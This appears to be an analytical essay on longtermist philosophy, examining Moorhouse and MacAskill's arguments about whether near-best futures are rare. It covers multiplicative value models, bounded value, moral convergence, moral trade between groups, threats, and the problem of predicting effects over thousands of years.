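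A civilisation that could design minds would have to go beyond those points. It might fill other star systems with "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but never learn anything or make a friend. On an objective-list theory, this would waste nearly all the value the future could have had. If hedonism is true, a civilisation of scholars and artists might waste nearly as much by not building the machines.

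Moorhouse and MacAskill list many more possible mistakes, such as banning the most valuable experiences or caring too little about later generations. For example, a society that discounted the future by 2% a year would accept one unit of benefit now even if it meant losing half a unit every year for a million years, starting two centuries from now.

These examples show that almost any future would be a disaster on at least one moral view. They don't show that near-best futures are rare, because only the correct view determines how good a future is. If hedonism is true, the happiness machines aren't a mistake, however much other people would dislike them. Near-best futures are rare only if societies face several moral questions like these, have no strong tendency to answer them correctly, and lose a lot of value from each wrong answer.

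### Multiplying the factors

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's simple model of these conditions, the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the others are. One bad factor can ruin an otherwise excellent future. If six factors are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78 but their product is only 0.02.

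With five factors, the average future is worth (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03, and the future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. The chance that the product exceeds some value x is

1 − x(1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24), where L = −ln x.

Half of 0.48 is 0.24, and the formula gives about a 1.5% chance of exceeding it.

The essay uses the 99.9th percentile in this example, but its formal definition of a best feasible future uses the 99.99th. On that definition, the best feasible future is worth 0.64, and only about 0.6% of futures are mostly-great. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view *fussy* if mostly-great futures would be very unlikely (they suggest less than 1%) unless people made more effort than they do today to bring about whatever is best. A view is *easygoing* to the extent that mostly-great futures would be likely. By their suggested threshold, the view in this example is fussy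 if the 99.99th percentile is used, but not if the 99.9th is.

Multiplication is plausible for some goods. Severe depression can make a person's life bad even if they have good health, close friends and plenty of money. But other goods can partly make up for one another, and for those an average might be a better model. The next table applies the formal definitions to several versions of the five-factor model.

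| How the model works | Best feasible future | Average future, as a share of the best feasible | Mostly-great futures | Near-best futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply independent factors from 0 to 1 | 0.64 | 5% | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| The same, but one cause sets all five factors equally | 1.00 | 17% | 13% | 2% |
| Average independent factors from 0 to 1 | 0.92 | 55% | 62% | 0.4% |
| Multiply independent factors from 0.8 to 1 | 0.92 | 64% | 95% | 0.5% |
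| The same, but one cause sets all five factors equally | 1.00 | 61% | 65% | 10% |

The share of mostly-great futures ranges from under 1% to 95% depending on the model's assumptions, so the model can't show that they are rare unless we already accept those assumptions. Nobody has measured these factors, and the uniform distribution from 0 to 1 is only a convenient choice. An optimist could reasonably argue that a rich and free society would rarely score 0.1 on happiness.

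Near-best futures are uncommon in every row because a score of 0.9 requires nearly all five factors to be high together. Even if no factor can fall below 0.8, at most one future in ten is near-best. The strong claim requires a near-best future, so these versions of the model count against it even where they support a weaker optimism.

### Whether good decisions come together

If one shared cause sets all five factors, the average value rises from 0.03 to 0.17, although each factor still averages 0.5. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* concludes from this that one decision-maker might do better than many, even if that person would handle each issue somewhat worse. For example, suppose a ruler's judgement sets all five factors to the same number, anywhere from 0 to 0.8. Each factor then averages only 0.4, but the expected value is 0.055, still higher than the 0.03 from five independent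 factors that average 0.5. Forethought adds several warnings, including that people who seek power for good ends may not use it as they expect.

Some causes probably affect many factors together. A society that reasons well and lets people argue freely should do better on both digital minds and wellbeing, while a cruel dictator could get both wrong. But because the questions differ, a society can still get one right and another wrong, as countries did when they abolished slavery and later built industrial farms.

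Uncoordinated research probably makes the factors more independent. One program might lengthen lives, another develop drugs that improve mood, and a third build digital minds, with nobody responsible for how the three fit together. The factors are presumably somewhere between fully independent and determined by a single shared cause. If they range from 0 to 1, most futures would then fall short of mostly-great, since 87% do even with a single cause.

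The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, because it multiplies positive numbers, which can't give a negative result. This is a serious omission, because a civilisation that filled galaxies with suffering would be far worse than an empty universe. Moorhouse says in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026) that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep their argument focused, not because they considered them very unlikely.

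If two factors could be negative, their product would be positive, and two terrible failures would count as a success. Allowing only one factor to be negative avoids this. Suppose quality of life ran from −1 to 1 and the other four factors still ran from 0 to 1. Half of all futures would then be worse than extinction, and the average value would be exactly zero. This would make near-best futures no more common, and would cast doubt on the optimist's weaker claim that the future would contain more good than bad.

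### How value grows with resources

The width of the range also depends on how much more value a civilisation can create with more resources. On a *linear* view, twice as many flourishing star systems are twice as good. People could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would be worth about one 20-billionth of the best feasible future.

Size may not be the main obstacle to a near-best future, since Moorhouse and MacAskill think humanity will probably settle other star systems if it survives. So their case that the range of near-best futures is narrow depends on the claim that the best uses of resources are much better than nearly all others. They cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence, because people may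 use such numbers loosely.

They add that even someone who is unsure whether the best uses are so much better should expect a distribution with a few extremely valuable uses. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the best use is a thousand times as good as a typical one, and a 90% chance that it is only slightly better. The expected gain from looking for the best use is then large, even though typical uses are probably almost as good.

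Linear views imply that a tiny chance of filling the universe is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Someone who dislikes this might say that value is *bounded*, so that no amount of good can take it above some limit. But if the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and countless alien civilisations exist, it makes almost no practical difference. Humanity could change the total only slightly, and over such a small change the value curve is almost straight, so half as much good from us would be worth almost exactly half as much. The range of near-best futures is then narrow for the same reason as on a linear view. This argument would fail if no one else existed anywhere.

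The limit could instead apply to humanity's contribution alone. If this limit is very high, value is again nearly linear in practice. If it is low, much depends on how we count good and bad things. Suppose x star systems' worth of good has a value of x/(1 + x), which puts a common-sense utopia around one star halfway to the limit. With *separate* counting, we apply this formula to the good and to the bad, then subtract the second result from the first. With *joint* counting, we subtract the bad from the good first and then apply the formula. The table assumes that humanity could settle 10²² star systems.

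| Future | Linear, or bounded for the whole universe | Humanity's contribution bounded, separate counting | Humanity's contribution bounded, joint counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia around one star | Almost 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every star settled, with resources used 1% as well as possible | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Every star settled, with one star system's worth of bad | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Every star settled, with a quarter of resources doing harm | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

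If goods and bads are counted separately, a vast civilisation gains almost no value from more good, but a single star system's worth of bad halves its value. That is one part in 10²², as if a world with $400 trillion of wealth spent four millionths of a cent on harm. If bads can add up without limit, as many people find plausible, the share of bad in a large civilisation must be even smaller for its future to be near-best.

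Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore call these views fussy. But the strictness comes from assuming that the civilisation spreads everywhere. If a civilisation spans only a thousand star systems and one part in a million of what it produces is bad, it scores 0.998 on the same formula, because the total amount of bad is still tiny. On these views, a small civilisation that stayed near home could easily be near-best, so the range of near-best futures is narrow only if humanity is likely to expand much further.

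The range of near-best futures is most clearly wide under joint counting, because a civilisation can do enormous harm and still score close to 1 as long as it does more good. Oddly, if two million galaxies contained exactly as much bad as good, adding one happy planet would raise the score from 0 to 0.5. Joint counting can also make extinction look attractive, as can any view that puts a low upper limit on value without a matching lower limit.

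Another objection applies to any view that limits the value of humanity's contribution alone. Suppose the rest of the universe is worth either 0 or 10, with equal chances. One plan adds 5 in both cases, so the total is 5 or 15. Another adds 16 if the rest is worth 0 and subtracts 4 if it is worth 10, so the total is 16 or 6. The second plan is plainly better, since an equal chance of 6 or 16 is better than an equal chance of 5 or 15. But someone who cares only about humanity's contribution, and gives little extra credit for adding more than 5, will choose the first.

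A reader posting as OscarD replied to MacAskill and finm with a view that avoids the problem of the one happy planet. He suggested multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population that rises more and more slowly, so one more planet barely changes either the average or the function's value. MacAskill answered that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar view, and that it still has to apply to humanity's contribution alone and would probably make extinction look good. OscarD agreed that these were important weaknesses.

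The range of near-best futures is wide if humanity's contribution has a low limit and we count good and bad jointly. It may also be wide if we count them separately and humanity stays small. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the joint views a narrow and implausible slice of the possibilities. The odd results are good reasons for doubt, but the linear view has odd results too, and we can't infer how likely each view is to be correct from the number of views on each side.

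Averaging the views doesn't settle it either. In one of their examples, common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views, so the average is 0.53 if all three are equally likely. They reject this average because it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using this method would then have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former weight in familiar choices, which seems absurd. The methods they prefer give the unbounded view more influence, but those methods are for deciding how to act when unsure and don't show which view is true.

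### If a pleasant world is enough

Some critics would reject the scale itself, which requires that any two futures be comparable. MacAskill calls this "a very substantive assumption". The philosopher Philippa Foot went further in 1985, arguing that talk of better and worse states of affairs has no clear meaning outside the aims of particular virtues such as benevolence. If she was right, near-best futures are neither rare nor common, which would undermine both the argument for a narrow target and the optimist's strong claim.

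Others think that the size of the future doesn't matter. In 1973 Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On this view, common-sense utopia is no worse for being small, though its inhabitants could still mistreat digital minds or misunderstand wellbeing. The philosopher John Broome raised a problem for this neutrality. Suppose that adding Maria with a wellbeing of 50 is exactly as good as leaving her out, and so is adding her with a wellbeing of 60. The two additions should then be equally good, but 60 is better for Maria and worse for nobody. Defenders can avoid the contradiction by saying that adding her is neither better nor worse than leaving her out, nor equally good, but then many futures can't be placed on a single scale of value.

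*Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a critique of MacAskill's earlier work, objects to the idea that the right response to value is to maximise it. Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale doesn't require maximisation, since someone can rank a gamble above a safe outcome and still think it wrong to impose the gamble on other people. Rejecting maximisation may therefore mean that people have no duty to seek a near-best future, but it doesn't make such futures more common.

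Moorhouse concedes some of this in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. He warns that a future scored near zero can sound barren even though its joy and freedom would be real and could far exceed everything good so far. He also says that someone who only needs their own part of the world to be as they want it, with nothing morally repugnant elsewhere, might reasonably expect a future that is great by their own standards. He thinks such views are harder to defend than they first appear, but not hopeless.

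Another contributor to the thread accepts that the target is narrow but doubts that people should aim for it. The contributor compares society to a ship in uncharted water, whose crew would do better to improve the ship so that it reliably moves to better regions, even if it never finds the best one. The contributor also mentions Gerald Gaus's book *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, which argues that pursuing an ideal society can mean giving up improvements closer to hand. This may be good advice, but it replaces the strong claim with the weaker one that the future would be better than today.

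Carl Shulman raised a different problem in reply to MacAskill and finm. If value depends on many fragile factors, fixing one still leaves the future close to worthless. Raising the future's value from a ten-billionth to a billionth of the best possible is a tenfold improvement, but the gain is tiny compared with the value of worlds where better reasoning, bargaining and wealth lead people to get things right systematically. He concluded that protecting those worlds from disaster matters far more than fixing single factors.

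MacAskill answered that fixing one factor achieves little if there are a hundred, but might achieve a lot if there are five, especially if the other four are already right. He agreed with Shulman about worlds where people come to understand what is best and pursue it. In those worlds, a near-best future could be likely however narrow the range of such futures is.

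## Whether people with other aims would reach a near-best future

People might reach a near-best future even if the range of such futures is narrow, just as evolution produced flight. The second half of the optimist's sixth premise is that they would do so by pursuing the aims they actually have. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider three cases: nobody tries to do what is best, most people come to try, or a minority tries and bargains with everyone else.

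People *aim at the good as such* if they want whatever is in fact best and would change their goals on learning what that is. Suppose Alice works to reduce poverty and learns that something else would do far more good. She would switch if she were aiming at the good as such, but she might carry on if what she cares about is poor people. Some philosophers call aiming at the good as such "fetishistic", because they think good people care about other people and not about goodness. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that a near-best future may depend on some people having this motive. Most researchers probably don't have it, at least at work, since a virologist who learned that auction theory mattered more would usually stay in virology.

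### If nobody aims at what is best

If near-best futures are rare and nobody is trying to reach one, people would be very unlikely to reach one unless something else led them there. For example, a ship's crew who care only about their wages may still reach the right island if the owner has chosen it and pays them only when they do their jobs. Research has many funders, but none of them has chosen a goal for research as a whole.

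Perhaps people who want good lives for themselves will make the future near-best without trying to. Similarly, hardly anyone in history has tried to make the whole world rich, yet it is far richer than it was a few centuries ago, because people who trade and cooperate can all gain.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two views that, taken together, might lead people with other aims to a near-best future. The first is that only wellbeing matters and more of it is always better. The second is that goodness is a quality of certain experiences, and that people who have those experiences notice it directly, much as people in pain can tell that pain is bad. If both views are true, everyone who looked for the best life might discover the same wonderful experiences and want more of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill see some merit in both views but aren't confident in either. Even if both are true, the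 best experiences may be open only to minds very unlike ours. A bat can't find out what it is like to be human and remain a bat, and people who want the best for themselves have no selfish reason to create other minds that could enjoy what they can't.

Without those views, what is best for people themselves often differs from what is best overall. People gain nothing for themselves by creating happy strangers in distant galaxies, though on the total view nearly all the value would be there. They may gain a lot by creating digital servants with poor lives. Wild nature might be valuable without being good for anyone, and on some egalitarian views it can be bad to make rich people even better off. People can also misjudge their own interests. Even if hedonism is true, they might refuse to become machines for having pleasant experiences, and they might even be reasonable to refuse.

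The comparison with wealth is also weaker than it looks. People want money whatever else they believe, because it is useful for almost any purpose, but what is ultimately good for them is much less obvious. The world's wealth is also impressive only when compared with past poverty rather than with the most that people could have produced. Moorhouse and MacAskill wonder whether a species with a termite-like urge to enrich the whole colony would have done better.

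People with other aims may also create value as a by-product, especially through research. Whatever people want in future, they will probably need knowledge, engineering and ways to satisfy their preferences, and some of these things may be good in themselves. If knowledge matters more than everything else, a civilisation full of successful research programs could do very well even if nobody considered how good the future was overall.

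People who want something only as a means stop when they have enough. Suppose Bob buys books to be well read and Alice wants to own as many as possible. If Bob stops at 2,000 and Alice reaches 100,000, his library is worth 2% of hers by her standard. Companies stop investigating a molecule once learning more would be unprofitable. The best things might also be useless for other purposes, as play may be, and some useful things might be bad in themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that useful goods could make the future very good in absolute terms without making it mostly-great.

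A better argument supports the weaker conclusion that technology could end much of the suffering people cause. People seldom want others to suffer, and they mostly cause suffering because it saves them effort or money. If better technology makes meat without animals cheaper than meat from animals, that reason for making animals suffer disappears. This might well happen, though chicken breeding increased suffering for decades, and a world without suffering could still be worth very little on the scale used here.

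### Whether most people would come to agree

People's aims may change. If most people with power came to understand what is best and wanted to bring it about, it wouldn't matter much how narrow the range of near-best futures is. Even a dictator might eventually work out what is good and do it. Moorhouse and MacAskill found that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed this.

In the written debate *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), MacAskill said that hardly anyone is interested in making sure that resources outside the solar system go to their best use. He added that people may actively oppose what is best if it requires sacrifices from those now alive or in power.

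Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people's current moral agreement to break down once everyone has plenty of health and wealth. That agreement gives some reason for hope, since nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, and many moral disputes are really about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia because they expect different consequences. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect theories of wellbeing to diverge under the same conditions. A life designed for pleasure might become a uniform state of bliss with hardly any preferences left, which people who value satisfied preferences might consider nearly worthless.

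Some of the present agreement also comes from conformity. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressured it intensely. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against new plural marriages, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could still move much further apart. Two people who start together will still be close after each walks ten metres, but they could be very far apart after a hundred miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill model reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time. Ten thousand times as much reflection would leave them a hundred times as far apart. The model assumes that nothing draws people towards a particular view, which is the point in dispute. If good arguments pulled everyone towards one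 view, people's views could stay close however long they reflected.

Past moral progress might be evidence that people are drawn toward moral truth, since most countries have abolished slavery, extended rights to women and at least claim to be democratic. But we judge this progress by the values it gave us. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to friends spread out along a beach at sunset, who each see a line of light on the water pointing straight at them, an image they take from Douglas Hofstadter. Liberal values may also have spread because the countries that held them won wars, because they suit industrial economies, or because countries that want to trade find it easier to have similar morals. The second cause would disappear if human labour lost its economic value, and the other two don't lead to moral truth in particular.

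It isn't even clear that values are converging. Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev reported in 2024 that over forty years Western countries had become more accepting of behavior such as divorce and homosexuality, while attitudes in Africa and Asia had stayed the same or moved the other way. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention this finding but say they haven't checked it. They add that some moral views would count much of recent history as decline. A total utilitarian might regret the fall in family size, because the United States would have over a billion people today if its fertility rate had never dropped below four.

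### Better advice and greater wealth

Future people may have much better help with moral questions. Bostrom once suggested that even our most celebrated philosophers can barely do philosophy at all. But advanced AI could correct factual and logical errors, think of arguments that no human would, and simulate what each person would believe after a million years of thought.

People would still have to want this advice. Politicians mostly choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their aims, not whether those aims are wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask readers to imagine buying a birthday present for their partner while suspecting that, if they reflected endlessly, they would see no reason to put their partner's interests above a stranger's. Most people would buy the present anyway. An adviser could try to explain the reasoning, but people might lack the concepts to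 follow it, as a Sumerian priest would if someone tried to explain online privacy.

People who do aim at the good as such have more reason to listen to each other, because each is unsure what is best and could learn from the others. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideal reasoners who start with the same prior probabilities and know each other's opinions must agree. This result may not apply to moral disagreement, because people seem to start with different priors and may have no neutral way to choose between them.

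Wealth could change what people do even if it doesn't change what they believe. To put numbers on the earlier argument that very rich people would spend nearly all their wealth on doing good, suppose someone spends x dollars on themselves and y dollars on doing good, and wants to maximise

100,000 × ln x + y.

If people value each extra dollar spent on themselves less than the one before, and beyond $100,000 value it less than a dollar spent on doing good, they will keep the first $100,000 of their income and give away the rest. They will give away nothing on an income of $50,000, 90% on $1 million, and 99.99% on $1 billion.

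The result depends on selfish appetites being limited, and MacAskill and Assadi doubted that they are. A person who always valued a dollar spent on monuments to themselves 1% more than a dollar spent on doing good would spend every spare dollar on monuments.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use billionaires' giving as evidence. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at an assumed return of 5%. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. This figure is inferred from the giving of a larger group. People with more than $30 million gave about $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold around a quarter of that group's wealth, so they gave $40–50 billion if they gave in proportion to their wealth.

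The 6% figure shows little more than that great wealth hasn't yet led its owners to give away most of their income. It would be about 10% at an assumed return of 3%, and it leaves out money that billionaires save now and give away later. In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that giving may be 20–50% of what billionaires pay out each year, excluding savings and investments. Ordinary households give away only a few percent of what they spend, so on this measure the evidence could even favour the argument from wealth. Neither figure measures how much of the money goes to the best causes.

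### Christiano's case for patience

Christiano has a different reason to expect altruism to grow. People who care about the distant future save more, and may have more children or put more effort into shaping institutions, so their influence should increase. Suppose these people own 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 5% a year while everyone else's grows by 2%. After about 160 years, they would own half.

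Selection doesn't seem to have favoured those who care most about the long run so far, and Christiano offers two explanations. Animals and organisations rarely plan today's actions by working backwards from a distant goal. People also can't pass on their values reliably, because children disagree with their parents, and a foundation's new staff gradually bring its aims back to those of the population they come from. Machine minds could plan over long periods and copy their values exactly. Selection would then favour whoever cared most about the long run, and he expects purely personal, short-term wishes to lose most of their influence.

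What remained would be people's wishes for the distant future. Christiano, a leading optimist, thinks these wishes mostly resemble people's stated moral views and would hold up fairly well under reflection. He guesses that if people bargained successfully, the result would be perhaps ten times worse by his own values than if those values alone had decided, but probably not a thousand times worse. He calls a factor of ten modest, but if his values alone would have led to a best feasible future, the bargained future would be worth about 0.1, far below the 0.9 that the strong claim requires.

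Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that patient people may prevail, but such people can be selfish or wrong, and lock-in might happen before they have had time to grow rich. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a reply to Christiano, goes further and questions whether people who share our values will have disproportionate influence, and whether they would make the future go well if they did. It concludes that so many unknown factors will interact that nobody has a principled way to put a precise probability on a good future. If that is right, it counts against confident pessimism as well as confident optimism.

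### A dilemma about moral facts

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument against widespread agreement is a dilemma. If *moral realists* are correct that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, good arguments might lead people from very different cultures to the same moral truths. But those truths might be strange and demanding. Some philosophers think nobody can sincerely hold a moral belief without feeling some motivation to act on it, in which case people may prefer not to learn the truth. Others think people can hold such a belief and not care, and plenty of people already believe they should give more to charity but don't do so.

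*Anti-realists* deny that there are objective moral facts. On one version of this view, the best future for each person is the one they would prefer after ideal reflection. This makes it easier for people to care about what is best, since it depends on their own preferences, but it removes the reason to expect different people to agree. They could agree if there were one correct way to reflect, but someone who doubts that there are objective moral facts should presumably doubt that too.

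Even people who seem to agree might want very different futures. Two anti-realists who both conclude that only pleasure matters still have to decide which experiences are most valuable and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. The philosopher Derek Parfit noted that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. They could instead rank experiences by how strongly they attract the mind that has them, but people also value sad films and exhausting exercise.

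Some readers told Moorhouse and MacAskill that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what those people want. This could bring anti-realists much closer together. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the readers' prediction to a six-year-old's confidence that she and a classmate will be best friends forever, since everyone may have changed beyond recognition by the time they finish reflecting.

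The dilemma is a good reason not to count on agreement, but both halves are open to doubt. The moral truth might not seem alien, and some people do act on demanding beliefs, for example by giving a kidney to a stranger. The half about anti-realism assumes that the best experiences are much better than the next best, but as the survey about people's most intense experiences showed, there is little evidence for such a large gap. If many different experiences were nearly as good, people could disagree about which was best and lose little.

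Agreement might also come too late or have no effect. Competition could decide the future instead, or people could adopt false beliefs that spread very easily and are hard to give up.

Someone who expects no agreement might decide to seek as much power as possible, so that at least their own values count. Tyler John, who advises philanthropists, said in Tremlett's symposium that attempts to change the long-run future are roughly long-term power grabs by people with particular values, though he called this view cynical and oversimplified. Moorhouse and MacAskill think seeking power is usually the wrong response. Suppose you hold a billionth of the world's power and could increase it a hundredfold. If nobody else's values ever come close to yours, this might raise the value of the future from a hundred-millionth to a millionth of what it would be if you had all the power. But if humans, aliens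 and AI systems would often come to agree, and a surviving future is worth 0.1 on the same scale, then raising the chance of survival by one in a hundred thousand would do about as much good. They think a person who devoted their life to this could raise the chance by more.

### If a minority bargains

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future is for some people to aim at the good as such and trade with everyone else. This minority could be as small as one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today. Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) describes such exchanges, which make the world better by the moral views of each party. For example, suppose Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter. Bob might start recycling if Annie stops littering, and both would think the world had improved.

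Suppose that 99% of people want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and care little about anywhere else. The other 1% want as many happy lives as possible, wherever they are, and 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If each group took a proportional share of every galaxy, the minority would get only 1% of what it wanted. But it could trade its share of the Milky Way for all the other galaxies. The majority would then have all of the Milky Way, and the minority would have all but one of the 20 billion galaxies. Both groups would get almost everything they wanted, so the future would be near-best whichever group was right.

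Many other differences allow trade. Some groups might want resources soon while others are happy to wait, and some might accept risks that others would give up resources to avoid. AI could also enable trades that don't happen today, by making good deals easier to find and enforcing contracts between parties that don't trust each other.

Trade helps much less when both groups want the same galaxies and each wants as many as it can get. Suppose one group wants blissful minds and the other wants wise ones, and the first controls 10% of resources. Without a deal, the first group gets 10% of what it wants and the second gets 90%. Both might do better by creating minds that are blissful and wise. The table shows the most the first group could get without leaving the second worse off.

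| Value of a shared mind to each group, compared with its ideal mind | Most the minority could get |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.15 |
| 80% | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.90 |

In the 80% row, half of all resources go to shared minds and half to minds designed only for wisdom. The majority gets 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90, the same as before, and the minority gets four times as much as it would alone. In practice, the majority would demand some of the gain. If the minority's view is correct, the future is near-best only when shared minds are almost ideal for both groups. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this often happens, because the best use of resources under each view is probably very specific.

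Groups with similar values can find it especially hard to trade. Two people who most want worship of different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

If value grows in proportion to resources, the value of the future depends heavily on how many resources people with the correct view control before they trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in N has altruistic preferences, altruists make up about ten in N of the people who want resources without limit, because altruists are unusually likely to care about distant galaxies. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, altruists would make up about 1% of that group. Without useful trades, they would get about 1% of what they wanted, even if they all agreed. Their share could shrink if wealth or reflection led other people to want galaxies too.

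### Threats and concentrated power

People who can make binding agreements can also make binding threats. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could commit herself to mistreating huge numbers of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If Bob gives in, he has less to spend on what he thinks is good, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, the world is worse by his values than if Alice had never existed. People with the correct moral view might do especially badly when threats are possible, since they may be less willing to make threats themselves.

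Carrying out even a few threats could undo most of the gains from trade. Suppose 1% of all resources go into making the worst possible things and the other 99% are used perfectly. If bad things count as much as good ones, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If they count ten times as much, it is worth 0.89, just below near-best. If they count a hundred times as much, it is worth −0.01, which is worse than extinction.

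Laws against blackmail and extortion already exist, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that any legal system could distinguish threats from legitimate conduct well enough to stop ones like Alice's. Researchers have published little on this, partly because writing about threats could make them more likely. In 2018 Tobias Baumann suggested that AI systems could adopt a *surrogate goal*, such as strongly disliking some harmless object, so that anyone threatening them would threaten to make that object rather than to cause real harm. This would work only if those making threats went along with it.

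Trade also requires that somebody with the right values has something to trade. Suppose one person in a thousand would come to hold the correct view, and those with power are a random selection. If 10,000 people share power, at least one of them will almost certainly hold it. The chance is 63% with a thousand people, 10% with a hundred, and 0.1% with a single ruler. These figures are probably too high, because people who gain that much power are not a random selection.

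A majority could do similar damage by banning what a minority values most. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to the way most rich countries ban psychedelic drugs, which most people don't want but some value highly. The timing of a bargain also matters, because people who aren't yet rich may gladly give up distant galaxies for a comfortable life, but might want the galaxies once they have everything else. People also don't yet know what they would want after long reflection, so they may be more willing to agree on a fair procedure now than later.

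Moral trade could let people with different aims bargain over galaxies without telling laboratories what to study, so an optimist about research could welcome it. But such trade needs reliable contract enforcement, protection against threats, and power spread among many people. Research programs could make each of these easier or harder to achieve, and no program is responsible for making sure that protection against threats comes first.

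### MacAskill's estimates

According to *Convergence and Compromise*, when MacAskill wrote *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he thought that a future in which humanity survives had an expected value of less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to close to 10% after coming across some of the arguments about agreement and trade. After studying them in more depth, he now estimates 5–10%. He leaves out the risk of suffering on an enormous scale, which could lower the figure a lot.

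An expected value limits the chance of a near-best future. If no future is worth less than zero, an expected value of 0.10 allows at most about an 11% chance of a future worth 0.9 or more, and 0.05 allows at most about 6%. Negative futures would loosen the limit, but only because their losses would offset some of the value of good futures in the average. MacAskill's numbers are personal judgements, and a few new arguments moved them by a factor of ten. Even his highest estimate would make the strong claim very probably false.

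In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse has since described two views on which people could remain optimistic. They might want whatever is ultimately valuable and trust future people to find it, or they might expect their own values to take so few resources to satisfy that trade would secure them. He also describes a disagreement that could make bargaining difficult. Some people think a great future has to remain recognisably human, while others think it has to be radically different from anything humans now value, perhaps with other beings in charge.

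The contributor to that thread who compared society to a ship in uncharted water points out that Moorhouse and MacAskill are also pessimistic about deliberately aiming at the best future. They think that agreement is unlikely and that threats or concentrated power could ruin the bargains, so people who try to reach the best future will probably miss it. This is a fair challenge to anyone who recommends trying, but it doesn't make people who never try any more likely to succeed.

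## Whether deliberate coordination does better

Uncoordinated research could lead to a future far short of the best feasible one and still be the best arrangement people can manage. Anyone who wants to coordinate research has to show that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks, including the damage from coordinators' mistakes. They have to show only that coordination would improve the odds of a near-best future, not that it would make one likely.

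### Four kinds of coordination

Under a *central plan*, one authority decides which questions everyone works on. Polanyi argued against this, and few people who write about the long-run future defend it. Most want narrower forms of coordination. Researchers or governments can *agree to limit* one line of work, as governments did with CFCs, and leave other work unrestricted. Funders can *shift priorities* by paying for neglected work, as supporters of differential technological development suggest. Researchers can also *share information about risk*, so that each group learns of dangers others have found but still makes its own decisions.

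A central planner has to compare every research program with every other. People who limit one line of work need to know only that the world would probably be better off without it. A funder needs to find a few projects better than those now funded, and can stop paying if they fail. Researchers who share information don't even have to agree on how to act on it.

In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that the program had helped immunise more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. But companies had nearly finished developing the first vaccines before the program began, so the money mostly paid for more doses. It is harder to know whether such a promise could redirect research that has barely started.

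Sharing information can come too late. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how scientific journals responded to two papers that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons. One was about a modified mousepox virus that overcame the resistance of mice, and the other about building poliovirus from scratch. The journals agreed to screen papers for such information and to ask outside experts whether to publish. But by the time an editor sees a paper, the researchers have already done the experiment.

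### Predicting effects over thousands of years

Coordinators who care about the long run have to predict how their choices will affect it. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Tarsney gives several reasons to doubt that they can. Political and economic experts often forecast badly, and their accuracy falls as they look further ahead. Small changes can have large, unpredictable effects in complex systems. It is also hard to find anyone who successfully predicted the effects of their actions even a few centuries later.

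Tarsney tests how much this matters by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. Spent on public health programs, it would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. It could instead go towards reducing existential risk. Tarsney assumes that if humanity devoted all its labour to survival for the next thousand years, it would raise its chance of surviving that period by one percentage point. The $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He intends this as a very low estimate.

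Even if the money saves humanity, a later event could cancel the difference it made. Another catastrophe might destroy the civilisation it saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have replaced it anyway. Let r be the expected number of such events per year. The chance that the difference lasts t years is then e^(−rt), and the average time it lasts is 1/r years. If humanity stays on Earth and produces v years of healthy life annually, the expected benefit is about

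p × v / r.

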